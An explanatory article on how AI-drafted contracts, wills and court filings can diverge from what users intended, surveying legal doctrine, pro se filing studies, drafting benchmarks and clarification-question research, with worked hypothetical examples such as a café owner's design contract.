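# Faithfully capturing user intent when an AI drafts binding documents

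## Binding documents and how people draft them with AI

A binding document changes someone's legal position once a person signs, accepts or files it. The common kinds are contracts, terms of service, wills and court filings. People who needed one used to hire a lawyer, fill in a standard form or write it themselves. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they have also been able to describe what they want to a language model, an AI system that produces text in reply to a typed request, and then sign or file the result.

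Different kinds of documents become binding in different ways. A contract needs mutual assent, which usually means one side makes an offer and the other accepts it, and consideration, which means each side gives something in exchange. Some contracts also need a signed writing, such as contracts for the sale of goods for $500 or more in most American states. A will needs nobody's agreement, but most legal systems require formalities such as witnesses. A complaint, which opens a civil lawsuit, takes effect when the plaintiff files it with the court, and it sets out the claims the defendant has to answer.

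The operative text of such a document is the part that creates, changes or ends rights and duties. In a lease, this includes "The Tenant shall pay $1,200 on the first of each month" but not an opening paragraph about how the landlord and tenant met, although a court may look at that paragraph if the rest is unclear. The document's legal effect is what it requires or permits in a given situation, as a competent court would read it. Two leases can therefore have the same effect for years while the tenant pays on time, but very different effects when the boiler fails.

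In January 2026, a Dutch court annulled a couple's marriage because of the wording used at their ceremony, although they argued that they had meant to marry, according to Arab News' *Dutch couple's marriage annulled due to ChatGPT speech* (2026). The couple, in Zwolle, had asked a friend to conduct an informal civil ceremony. Dutch law requires spouses to declare that they will fulfil the legal duties of marriage, and the court found that the words they used contained no such declaration, AFP (2026) reported. AFP and Arab News both reported that the friend had used ChatGPT for the text. The couple deny it, NL Times (2026) reported, and have since married again.

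### Why a signature binds someone who did not read

In contract law, the rule that favours the words over the signer's private understanding is called the duty to read. Knapp (2015) observes that American courts state it in two ways. Some say that people have a duty to read before signing, while others presume that whoever signed knew and accepted the terms. Under either version, a signer usually cannot escape a term by proving that she never read it.

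The usual defence of holding people to contracts they haven't read is that if every signer could plead ignorance, the other side could never rely on a signature. According to FindLaw's *Duty Owed to Illiterates*, Mississippi's courts treat even a person who cannot read as knowing what the text says, and consider it negligent not to find someone to read it aloud. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Best Practices for Defeating Attempts to Void Contracts* describes a case in which a court ruled that a clause limiting a signer's rights bound him even if the page containing it was missing when he signed, because the first page referred to it.

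Knapp would keep less of the rule than this. An earlier Knapp chapter, *Is There a 'Duty to Read'?* (2013), lists ways courts should not apply it and keeps only the principle that people who knowingly and voluntarily agree to written terms should answer for them, absent fraud, mistake or another excuse. Courts recognise exceptions. Online terms bind a shopper only if the site gives conspicuous notice of them, and two federal appeals courts have refused to enforce arbitration clauses that manufacturers put in brochures inside the product's box, as LexisNexis' *Drafting Blunder* recounts. In a 2018 case reported in the New York Appellate Digest, a father signed papers transferring two condominium units when he believed he was transferring one. The court refused to dismiss his fraud claim outright because he alleged a relationship of trust with the defendant, his son.

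These exceptions mostly depend on something the other party did, such as burying a term or abusing the signer's trust. A person who had her own chatbot write the contract and then gave it to the other side to sign can point to little such conduct. Courts can sometimes correct a document that records a deal wrongly, but ordinarily a contract binds the person who signed it.

### From prompt to draft

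A model answers a user's typed request, called a prompt, by building a text piece by piece, each time choosing words that are likely to follow the prompt and what it has written so far. It learned those likelihoods from an enormous body of writing, including contracts and court papers. The law professor Spencer Williams, in *Generative Contracts*, gives the example of "Jack in the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "Box". Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, which is why a request for a lease produces a lease and not an essay about leases. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its system similarly in court when an insurer sued it over a woman's ChatGPT-written filings. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) quotes the company as saying the system works by "predicting the most appropriate sequence of words based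 on its training". A one-sentence prompt for a document therefore settles a handful of terms, and the model fills in the rest with whatever usually appears in documents of that type.

With older drafting software, such as LegalZoom's, customers picked from a fixed list of clauses. This made the forms rigid, but a person had at least written each clause before any customer saw it.

### Who drafts this way, and why

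Cost is the most obvious reason. Williams cites a 2017–2018 survey that put the average American consumer lawyer at $345 an hour, while the paid version of ChatGPT cost $20 a month in 2023. Williams also cites a 2022 finding by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, that low-income Americans got too little help, or none, for 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. Among high-income households the figure was still 78 percent. Some places also have very few lawyers to hire. Parts of rural northern Wisconsin have one for every 4,452 residents. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026) calls self-representation in these conditions a necessity.

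Some people also draft with AI because they can't find a lawyer to take their case. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google who wanted to sue four universities for rejecting his son. Zhong approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, but none took the cases, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI.

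Small firms face the same hourly rates for agreements that may be worth only a few thousand dollars. They often use AI in place of blank forms, which legal publishers have offered for decades, as O'Neal notes in *Pro Se Filings On the Rise with AI, LLM Support*. Lawyers use AI too, but they can read the draft with some idea of what should be in it. Williams reports that the law firm Allen & Overy gave its attorneys a chatbot, and that the accounting firm PwC arranged access to a legal AI product for more than 4,000 of its legal staff.

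Most contracts and wills are private, so the usable counts of AI drafting come from court filings. Kalish wrote in October 2026 that two studies had found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers, though neither study's headline figure exactly matches that.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, randomly sampled 200 federal civil complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. They counted a complaint if Pangram gave any positive probability that AI had written some of it. The share was 1.0 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18.0 percent in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and by people without lawyers, and it is small enough that sampling error gives the 2026 figure a range of roughly 13 to 24 percent. Shah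 and Levy think the true figure is higher because lawyers and journalists supply much of the public archive they used, so it contains few complaints by self-represented people.

The second study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson 2026), looks only at people without lawyers. Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 of their complaints, mostly about civil rights, on three traits of AI prose: even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary, and words that chatbots overuse. Some people write this way without AI, so Cohen-Sasson took the share of complaints that scored above a threshold and subtracted the share that did so before ChatGPT. The resulting estimate of AI use was 13.9 percent for freely drafted complaints and 4.3 percent for those on court templates. Both figures are averages over nearly three years when the rate was rising, so they understate the level at the end.

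Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark behind the AI detector Pangram contained no legal text, that such tools tend to flag writing by non-native English speakers, and that paraphrasing cut one detector's accuracy from 70.3 percent to 4.6 percent. The lack of legal text looks manageable, since Pangram flagged only one of Shah and Levy's 800 complaints from before 2023. That check is weaker for self-represented people writing in a second language, who were rare in the sample. Paraphrasing, by contrast, would make the counts too low. A reasonable guess is that by early 2026 AI wrote at least part of one in five or six federal complaints, and of a larger share of those filed by people without lawyers.

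The Georgetown critique also disputes whether AI caused the rise in self-representation, from about 11 percent of federal civil cases to 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. Household debt and a retreat in federal enforcement might explain some of it. The question is still open, but people are filing AI-written text regardless of why they are in court.

Cohen-Sasson also found that the freely drafted complaints the score flagged cited more law than the unflagged ones, with a median of 6.01 citations per thousand words against 4.40. Yet among the cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the others. The data don't show whether AI made the complaints worse or people with weak claims were more likely to use it. Cohen-Sasson says these plaintiffs have gained "access to drafting", as distinct from the ability to get a result. They were not especially poor,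 since flagged complaints came with a fee waiver about as often as the rest.

### Generative contracts

Williams makes a detailed case for letting consumers draft their own agreements with AI. Williams defines a "generative contract" as one that an AI system writes entirely from the user's prompts. In June 2023, Williams had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, draft thirteen kinds of contract, including an employment agreement, a residential lease and a bill of sale. Most of the prompts were a single sentence, and they required no legal knowledge. In one, Williams requested a consulting contract for "Small Corp. to hire Alice Apple in California" as an engineer at $200 an hour.

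Williams found the drafts short, readable and functional, meaning that each captured the deal in the prompt. Williams also thought a court would almost certainly enforce them, because each set out the elements of a contract definitely enough. But the drafts had flaws. The commercial lease had no term on subletting, and a contract for monthly gardening required the gardener to carry workers' compensation insurance. The consulting agreement named the consultant as Alice Brown, included an unrequested promise by each side to cover certain losses of the other, and had no clause about who owns the work.

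Williams concedes that a lawyer would do better, but argues that this is the wrong comparison for people who were never going to hire one. Their alternative is a handshake deal, and Williams thinks the AI draft is probably at least as good. That seems right for a deal that would otherwise leave no record, but it is less clear when the draft gets something wrong. After a handshake deal, two people can still argue about what they said. Several of the GPT-4 contracts contain a clause under which the document replaces all earlier oral agreements, so a faulty draft could leave a user worse off than having no written contract.

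Williams's longer demonstration has the same difficulty. Two imaginary people, Alice and Bob, use ChatGPT to write a contract for a $5,000 used car. The first draft sells the car "as is", which neither had requested. They ask what that means, Bob dislikes the answer, and they replace the clause with a thirty-day warranty capped at $1,000. The process works well in this case. They also ask for Bob to have ten days to pay after receiving the car. In the first draft, Alice hands over the car and the signed certificate of title once Bob has paid, whereas in the revised draft she hands over both on signing. She had agreed to let Bob drive the car away before paying, but neither of them had mentioned the title. Williams presents the change as a successful edit.

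No real buyers or sellers took part, and no court or panel of lawyers graded the contracts. OpenAI has also long since superseded GPT-4, so a mistake like the wrong surname is poor evidence about current models. But a one-sentence request still leaves much of a contract unspecified, however good the model is. Enforceability also makes an unwanted term expensive, though Williams counts it in the drafts' favour.

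### The café owner's contract

Suppose a café owner hires a designer for $12,000, in three payments of $4,000. She asks an AI to write the contract and tells it, "I own the designs, and either of us can stop with two weeks' notice." The draft looks professional, and they both sign it. The designs become hers under its ownership clause "upon payment in full of all fees under this Agreement."

After the second payment, she gives two weeks' notice and stops. She has paid $8,000. The fees under the agreement come to $12,000, so on the most likely reading she has not paid in full and owns none of the designs.

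## What a user's intent is and how a drafting system learns it

The café owner's intent could mean the words she typed, the aim behind them, what she would have said about a case she never considered, or the understanding she shared with the designer. The contract matches some of these better than others.

The draft matches her words fairly well. "I own the designs" doesn't specify when her ownership begins, and a clause that makes them hers on full payment is a reasonable way to settle that. Someone comparing the draft with the prompt line by line would probably approve it.

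Suppose she wanted to put the logo on cups and signs without needing anyone's permission, and to be free to drop the designer if the work disappointed her. Under the contract, she loses the designs if she uses her right to stop before the last payment, so the two things she requested conflict.

She had never thought about stopping after two of the three payments. If someone had asked her about it the day before she signed, she would probably have said that she would keep what she had paid for, but the contract fails to capture that intent.

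The designer also signed the contract, and may have assumed that nothing transfers before the last payment. If so, the two never shared an intention about early termination, even if the owner's own answer would have been clear. A judge who corrects a contract usually looks for what both parties meant, while user intent covers only the owner's words, her aim and the answer she would have given. A will has no other party, so this difference doesn't arise.

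A clause that gave her the designs on signing, even if she hadn't paid for them, would follow her words more literally, but the designer would be unlikely to agree to it knowingly. A clause that transferred only the finished image files would also fit her words, but when a sign maker asked for the editable originals, she would discover that the contract didn't include them.

### Hard cases

Some users want things that conflict. A father may want his will to treat his two children equally, but also to leave the family shop, which is most of what he owns, to the daughter who runs it. No will can fully do both. A drafting system has to show him the conflict and let him choose, rather than decide for him by splitting the shop in half without telling him.

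Other users want something the law won't enforce. An employer in California may request a clause that stops an employee from joining a competitor, although California law makes nearly all such clauses void. Including the clause would follow the employer's instructions without achieving their aim. If that aim is to keep a customer list from rivals, a confidentiality clause may partly achieve it, even though the employer never mentioned one. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in court papers, which they call "blind compliance", using *PLAWBENCH*, a test of legal work under Chinese law. Models drafted lawsuits as instructed even when the client had no right to sue or the court was the wrong one, when they should have pointed out the flaw.

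A user may also have no view until someone asks. For example, the café owner may not have considered whether the designer can show the café's logo in a portfolio. The owner might say yes if the question mentions that most designers do this, and no if it mentions that rival cafés might see it. The wording of the question then partly creates the intent the system was trying to find. Lauritsen and Westermann (2026), in *In With the Old*, warn against "excessive suggestiveness" in systems that help people write legal documents, and expect critics to attack some of this help as coaching the witness.

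That criticism applies most strongly to court filings, which have to be true as well as say what the user wants. Anyone who signs a complaint in an American federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. Lauritsen and Westermann gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a tenant's note that a water leak had ruined a computer. The model wrote that the computer was "an essential item for both my personal and professional activities". Lauritsen and Westermann did not count such elaborations as invented facts, since they follow naturally from the loss. That seems too lenient for a text someone will file. The tenant may have used the computer only for games, in which case she could not truthfully make the claim even if she liked the sentence.

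### Cases the user never considered

A sceptic could object that users have no intent about cases they didn't foresee. An intent is a state of mind, and the café owner had none about stopping after two payments, because the possibility never occurred to her. The draft therefore had no intent to match or miss. Any claim about what she would have said is a guess, and as the portfolio question shows, the answer may depend on how someone asks.

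The sceptic is probably right that no single answer exists, but she would have rejected some answers under any fair phrasing of the question. If someone had asked her in advance whether she should pay $8,000 and own nothing, she would have refused, or at least wanted a lower price. She might have accepted, for example, owning the finished pieces, owning everything for a closing fee, or having permission to keep using the logo. Her intent doesn't determine which of these the draft should contain, but it rules out the arrangement she got. A draft can therefore be unfaithful even when the user's intent doesn't single out one correct draft.

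Hindsight complicates this reply, because people reject an outcome more readily once they have suffered it. The designer might have charged more for any other arrangement, and the owner might have decided to take the risk. The fair test is whether she would have rejected the outcome before signing, knowing what the alternatives cost. In some remote cases even that test gives no result, so it makes little sense to call the draft faithful or unfaithful. A system also can't safely assume that the owner wanted whatever is usual in such deals. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), models inferring a term without seeing the contract did barely better than chance on one unusual deal.

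### Intent fidelity

Intent fidelity is the degree to which a document's legal effect matches the user's intent across the situations that matter. To assess it, one takes each situation, such as the designer falling ill or the café changing owners, works out what the document requires, finds out what the user wants, and checks whether they agree. Wording matters only through the outcomes it produces, so two leases with hardly a sentence in common can be equally faithful, and one misplaced "not" can ruin a draft that otherwise repeats the user's request exactly. Situations should count for more the likelier and more serious they are, though turning that into a score is a separate problem.

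Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis*, compare outcomes in this way for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money automatically. They had models rebuild programs from plain-English descriptions, ran the same transactions through the original and the copy, and counted how often the two behaved alike. They distinguish matching behavior from what the author wanted, since the original program may be a poor record of its author's wishes. Anyone who graded an AI-drafted lease against a lawyer's lease would face the same difficulty.

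Fidelity differs from legal validity, which *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as whether an output is legally sound and defensible. The café contract hurts the owner because it is valid. Fidelity also differs from fairness, since a harshly one-sided lease may carry out the landlord's wishes exactly. Good style makes a draft easier to check, but a clear sentence can still state the wrong rule.

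Improving a document in one of these respects can make it less faithful. Goel and colleagues' earlier system checked each program it had written for security weaknesses, then rewrote the code to remove them. When the system started from complete requirements, this rewriting cut agreement with the original from 95.3 to 82.5 percent of transactions. A model classified 341 of the changed behaviours, 80 percent as breaking a stated requirement and 14 percent as blocking a real weakness. A drafting system that adds protective clauses to strengthen a contract could plausibly make it less faithful in the same way.

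### How a model settles an unclear request

"The designs" could mean the final logo or every rejected sketch, and "own" could mean holding the copyright or just having the files. A model drafting the contract has to write something, and it usually picks one reading without mentioning the others.

Models often answer ambiguous questions without asking for clarification, even when they can recognise the ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For instance, the answer to who played Annie depends on the film version. When told to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones around 60 to 80 percent of the time. When simply told to answer, the models asked for clarification in at most about 5 percent of cases. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people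 rate as helpful.

Those models date from the time of GPT-4.1 or earlier, and later ones differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on three models that worked through office tasks with information missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

The harm from going ahead with incomplete instructions depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, each in a complete version and in versions that obscured or omitted the goal, the background or the limits on what the model could do. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, so users could at least see that something had gone wrong. When the limits were unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but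 the share of runs that stayed within the intended limits fell by 73 points. A large fall was likely because no one had clearly stated the limits. Still, users could tell almost nothing from finished work about whether the model had kept to them, and they may have the same difficulty with a contract that looks complete.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call this behaviour ambiguity collapse. It happens when an expression has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out the meaning. The term covers both ambiguity proper, where a word has separate meanings ("designs" could mean the logo or the sketches), and vagueness, where a single meaning has unclear boundaries (nobody can say exactly which round of changes goes beyond "reasonable revisions"). Their theory excludes cases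 where context makes one reading clearly correct.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' legal example is an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. The model answered without qualification that the installation counted, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. The researchers object more to the assumption that one correct answer existed than to the inconsistency. They argue that the reader loses sight of competing readings, and that the model's criteria replace the reader's while looking neutral. If many people rely on the same few models, one reading may also become the standard everywhere.

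Vague wording can be useful. Diplomats leave clauses vague so that states with different interests can sign. Two small businesses may agree on "reasonable revisions" for the same reason, and a model that changes this to "two rounds" could start an argument they had chosen to avoid.

The theory is a conceptual argument that doesn't measure how often collapse does harm, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often pick one reading to be useful. The complaint probably needs narrowing for binding documents. Someone eventually has to decide what "designs" covers, and leaving it open may only leave the decision to a judge. The main harm is that the user doesn't know the model made a choice.

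### When a question is worth asking

The obvious remedy is to ask the user, but a system that asked about every possible reading would soon exhaust her patience. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, choose questions with a standard tool from decision theory. The system holds a belief b, which assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. V(b) is the expected value of the best action under that belief, and V_post(b, q) is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer to question q. The value of the question is the difference:

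VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)

The system asks only if this exceeds c, the cost to the user of answering.

To use invented numbers, suppose the model estimates a 30 percent chance that the café owner cares who owns the designs if she stops early. If she does care, the usual clause gives her a one-in-ten chance of losing $8,000, an average cost of $800. A protective clause would add $500 to the designer's price. If the model doesn't ask, its best choice is the usual clause, at an expected cost of 0.3 × $800 = $240. If it asks first, it can add the protective clause only when she wants it, at an expected cost of 0.3 × $500 = $150. Asking saves her an average of $90, and answering takes her a few seconds.

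Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Contracts are harder because the model has to supply the possibilities, the probabilities and the stakes itself. If it leaves early termination out of the possibilities, it has no basis for asking the user about it.

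Goel and colleagues' experiments suggest which questions tend to help. Working from a short description, a model wrote programs that behaved like the originals on 55.6 percent of transactions. Answers to a fixed list of ten questions raised this to 76.0 percent, and a complete requirements document raised it to 91.0 percent. Three to five well-chosen questions gave 60 to 75 percent of the list's benefit. The most useful ones covered who may do what, when an action should fail, what caps apply and whether anything is unusual, while a question about prices added little. One description omitted who could use the program's functions, so the model restricted some of them to the owner, and its program matched the original on only 25 percent of transactions. After the client explained that anyone could use those functions, the program matched on every transaction. Similarly, the café owner knew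 her price but hadn't thought about what happens when a deal breaks off.

Real clients would help less than this, because the client in these experiments was another model that had been given the original program and could always answer. The questioning models also chose poor stopping points. One that was allowed to choose when to stop asked 4.7 questions on average and scored 5.4 points below the result of asking all ten.

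Training can make a system's questions much better. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, removed details from descriptions of pictures and rewarded a small model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. The model recovered 14.8 percent of the details without asking questions, 27.7 percent when it asked questions before training, and 78.2 percent when it asked them after training. In a study with 76 people, the trained model also helped participants get closer to a target picture with fewer questions. Those participants had already seen the picture they wanted, but someone deciding who should own half-finished designs has to make up her mind before she can answer.

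### Guided interviews

Older software didn't have to choose which questions to ask, because a lawyer wrote them in advance. In document assembly, available since the 1980s, an expert prepares a questionnaire and a template with blanks and optional passages. The user's answers fill the blanks and determine which passages stay in. Lauritsen and Westermann report that LawHelp Interactive, a free American service that mostly uses the HotDocs program, has delivered over a million sets of documents in each of the last several years.

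An interview of this kind never omits a required question or changes a clause whose wording the lawyer set. But it can't cover anything the lawyer didn't foresee, and it gives little help with long answers. In Washington State's interview for domestic violence protection orders, for example, users must describe what happened in an empty text box, largely on their own.

Lauritsen and Westermann tested whether a model could do the interviewing. They gave GPT-4o written requirements for a tenant's letter, a sale contract and an employment contract, with five flawed drafts of each. The model asked for the missing information and then wrote the document from the researchers' answers. Its questions covered every gap in all the letters and employment contracts and in four of the five sale contracts. In the other sale contract, it overlooked that the date of sale may differ from the date of delivery.

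The finished texts were less reliable. All five letters and four sale contracts met the requirements, but only one employment contract did. The employment template had fixed wording, which the model often altered, for example by inserting a date. The model also asked questions its instructions didn't call for, though a careful lawyer might well ask them, such as what would happen if a buyer never collected a bicycle. Fifteen drafts from an old model are limited evidence, but they make it sensible to combine the two methods, as Lauritsen and Westermann propose, with an expert's script determining what the system must find out and a model handling the conversation.

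### What models find out from clients

PLawBench tests how well models ask questions about legal problems. Its 850 tasks, which 39 legal experts helped write, come from real judgments, consultation records and law firms' cases. In 60 of them, a member of the public describes a problem vaguely or emotionally, or leaves out an awkward fact, and the model has to ask for what is missing. For example, someone who says they were "defrauded" may have a dispute that doesn't meet the legal definition of fraud. Models earn points for asking about facts that the person never mentioned and that could change the legal result. Across 24 models, scores ranged from 27.8 percent of the available points for Ernie 5.0 to 79.6 percent for GPT-5.2. A model graded the responses, and in a trial its consultation scores correlated at 0.86 with those of human experts.

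*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in whole conversations with a simulated client. For each of 461 Chinese and American court cases, the client was given the party's own version of events, parts of which the court had often rejected. Each model had up to ten turns with the client before submitting a legal memo. GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, gathered 84 percent of the facts but asked only 58 percent of the follow-up questions that experts considered necessary. It scored 56 percent on interpreting the facts and resolving the legal issues. In one pay dispute over a bonus, Claude Opus 4.6 gathered 95 percent of the facts but resolved none of the issues. It had accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, without first checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus.

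Both benchmarks concern the facts of a dispute, for which experts or a court can supply the right answer. Nobody keeps a record of what a café owner would have chosen, and none of these studies had real people answer questions about a document of their own. Zhang and colleagues ran every case with four types of client. The models did almost as well with clients who challenged them as with cooperative ones, but worse with clients who said little or deferred to the lawyer. That result probably applies to drafting too, since a person who types one sentence and accepts the resulting draft is both saying little and deferring.

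## How a draft comes to mean something the user did not want

Someone who types one sentence and signs the result has left most of the terms to the model. Some will suit her, but others will be departures, meaning points where the document's legal effect differs from what she wanted. The table gives an invented example of each main kind of departure. The kinds can overlap, since a change made during revision may also remove an exception.

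| Departure | What the user asked for | What the draft says |
|---|---|---|
| Missing exception | A consultant will keep a client's information secret | "The Consultant shall not disclose the Client's information to any person." |
| Unrequested addition | A cleaning contract for one year | "This Agreement renews for further one-year terms unless a party gives sixty days' notice." |
| Default term in place of the user's choice | "Either of us can end it with a week's notice" | "Either party may terminate this Agreement on thirty days' written notice." |
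| Wrong legal category | "I own the logo" | "The Designer grants the Client a non-exclusive licence to use the Logo." |
| Conflicting clauses | A one-year lease that the tenant can leave early | Clause 4: "The Tenant may terminate on one month's notice." Clause 12: "The Tenant shall pay rent for the full twelve months." |
| Wrong jurisdiction | A loan between two sisters in Leeds | "The laws of the State of Delaware govern this Agreement." |
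| Change during revision | Rent due on the 5th instead of the 1st | The rent day moves, but the landlord's duty to give "24 hours' notice" before entering also becomes "reasonable notice". |

The thirty-day notice period is the easiest to catch, because the user only has to compare it with the week's notice she asked for. The renewal clause is also in the draft, but nothing in her request would prompt her to look for it, and it has no effect for the first ten months. If she then misses the deadline for giving notice, she owes the cleaner for a second year.

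The sisters in Leeds would probably notice "Delaware" if they read that far, but other mistakes about jurisdiction give the reader no such clue. A contract can name the right place and still contain a term that the local courts won't enforce, like the California employer's ban on joining a competitor.

A user can read the word "licence" in a draft without knowing what it means. A licence is permission to use something that someone else still owns, whereas an assignment transfers ownership. The client can print the logo on her cups under either, so she may not discover the difference until a rival café starts using the same logo with the designer's permission, which a non-exclusive licence allows.

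Each clause of the lease looks fine alone, so unless the tenant compares clause 12 with clause 4, he discovers the conflict only when he moves out and the landlord demands the remaining rent. To spot a change made during revision, a person has to compare two versions. Word processors can highlight the differences, but someone who keeps only the latest draft from a chat window has no earlier version to compare it with.

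A missing exception is hard to notice because nothing in the draft points to it. A consultant's promise never to disclose her client's information sounds sensible, but she breaks it when she sends the client's invoices to her accountant. A lawyer would probably see the gap, because confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosure to professional advisers and to courts that order it.

When a will differs from what the person who made it wanted, the difference often comes to light when that person dies. Suppose a man leaves his savings "to my grandchildren Ana, Ben and Carla", and a fourth grandchild is born a year later. He may never realise that the will gives her nothing, and by the time his family argues about it, he is dead and can't explain what he meant.

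### Defects in single clauses

Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, measured how often models write defective clauses. They had four models draft 22 types of clause, including confidentiality, termination, indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses) and limits on liability. Each prompt targeted one of 34 failure modes, such as an omitted procedure or a term that conflicts with consumer law, and placed the clause in a contract between a business and either another business, a consumer or a government body. The main count is 8,956 scored clauses, but the breakdown by risk level adds up to 8,869.

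Each clause is scored on nine qualities from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or likely to end in litigation), and its worst score becomes its risk level. Of the clauses, 23.9 percent were at level 1, 16.8 percent at level 2 (generally safe), 36.3 percent at level 3 (ambiguous or risky), and 22.9 percent at level 4 (seriously defective or possibly unenforceable). Only seven clauses reached level 5.

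| Model | Level 1, all contracts | Levels 4–5, all contracts | Levels 4–5, business | Levels 4–5, consumer | Levels 4–5, government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% | 25.1% | 29.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% | 22.8% | 31.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% | 25.7% | 32.9% | 24.8% |

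Several of the defective clauses match the kinds of departure above. GPT-5.4 Nano wrote that "provider liability shall not exceed fees paid under this agreement", with no exception for fraud or breaches of confidentiality. A jurisdiction clause put the agreement under "applicable law" without choosing which law. Another clause let a provider use customers' content "to improve services", without specifying whether that included training an AI model on it.

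The models scored best on formal drafting, internal coherence and fit with the scenario. They did worse on legal compliance, sharing risk between the parties and staying reliable when the prompt varied. A user who judges a clause by how professional it sounds is therefore checking what the models do best.

These rates don't transfer to ordinary requests or to current leading models, because the prompts aimed at known weaknesses and all four models were small and cheap to run. The judges were also models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B assessed every clause and then ranked one another's assessments, and the top-ranked assessment set the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was also one of the drafters. People reviewed about a tenth of the clauses, but Narayanan and Singh leave the study of agreement between raters to future work.

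The scores also measure legal quality more than how faithfully a clause follows the user's intent. A software seller who wants to exclude all liability could get a level 4 clause that follows her instructions exactly. Because the models wrote one clause at a time, the test could provide little evidence about conflicts between clauses in a whole contract.

### Lawyers and models on the same tasks

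Lawyers' drafts have defects as well. LegalBenchmarks.ai compared 13 AI tools with a group of in-house commercial lawyers who averaged ten years' experience, the legal technology blog LawSites reported in September 2025. Both groups drafted from the same 30 tasks, and a draft counted as reliable if it was factually accurate and legally adequate. The lawyers' drafts were reliable 56.7 percent of the time, and the AI tools' drafts 57 percent on average. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3 percent and the best lawyer 70 percent, a difference of one task out of 30.

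The comparison covered 450 drafts, fifteen per task. If every tool attempted every task, lawyers wrote only two of the fifteen. That is too few to establish how reliable lawyers are in general, but the differences in what went wrong are still useful.

The lawyers were better at working out what the client wanted, avoiding needless concessions to the other side and combining information from several sources. One task involved drafting from a template, a term sheet and some emails. Only the human lawyer took the parties' complete details from a screenshot, while every AI draft had incomplete or inaccurate company details. Models have improved a good deal since then, so they may no longer make this particular mistake.

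The AI tools were better than the lawyers at copying a stated term. When a task called for a 10 percent penalty, all of the tools wrote 10 percent, but one lawyer wrote 9. This suggests that AI tools will seldom substitute a default term for a number the user typed. The risk is probably greater for anything the user expressed loosely or left the drafter to infer, where the lawyers did better.

In tasks with high legal risk, specialised legal tools flagged the risk in 83 percent of their drafts and general-purpose tools in 55 percent, but the lawyers never did. One such task involved a penalty clause that New York courts might not enforce. A warning lets the user choose a different term before signing, a benefit that the reliability score doesn't measure.

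### Results on current models

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. Harvey argues that earlier legal tests covered only short tasks, such as reading a contract and answering a question about it. In the new benchmark, a model receives a set of files and the tools to work on them, and must produce a finished piece of legal work.

Harvey wrote the tasks and the grading rules, but the most recent results come from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. For *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on November 19, Vals AI ran 44 models on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Two models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the work against a list of criteria for each task. A model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion, and its final score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

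Gemini 4 Argon came first, meeting 96.3 percent of the criteria but passing only 27.1 percent of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6 percent and passed 16.3 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 5 percent. If a model had a 96.3 percent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would meet all the criteria in a 35-criterion task about 27 percent of the time, so much of the failed work was probably close to complete.

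A missing exception could harm a client far more than a missing cross-reference, but either one fails the task, even if the model meets every other criterion. The score is therefore a poor estimate of how often clients would be harmed, though it suggests that even the best current model often misses something a lawyer would have to catch. The tasks also span many kinds of legal work, including litigation, so the score doesn't measure contract drafting alone.

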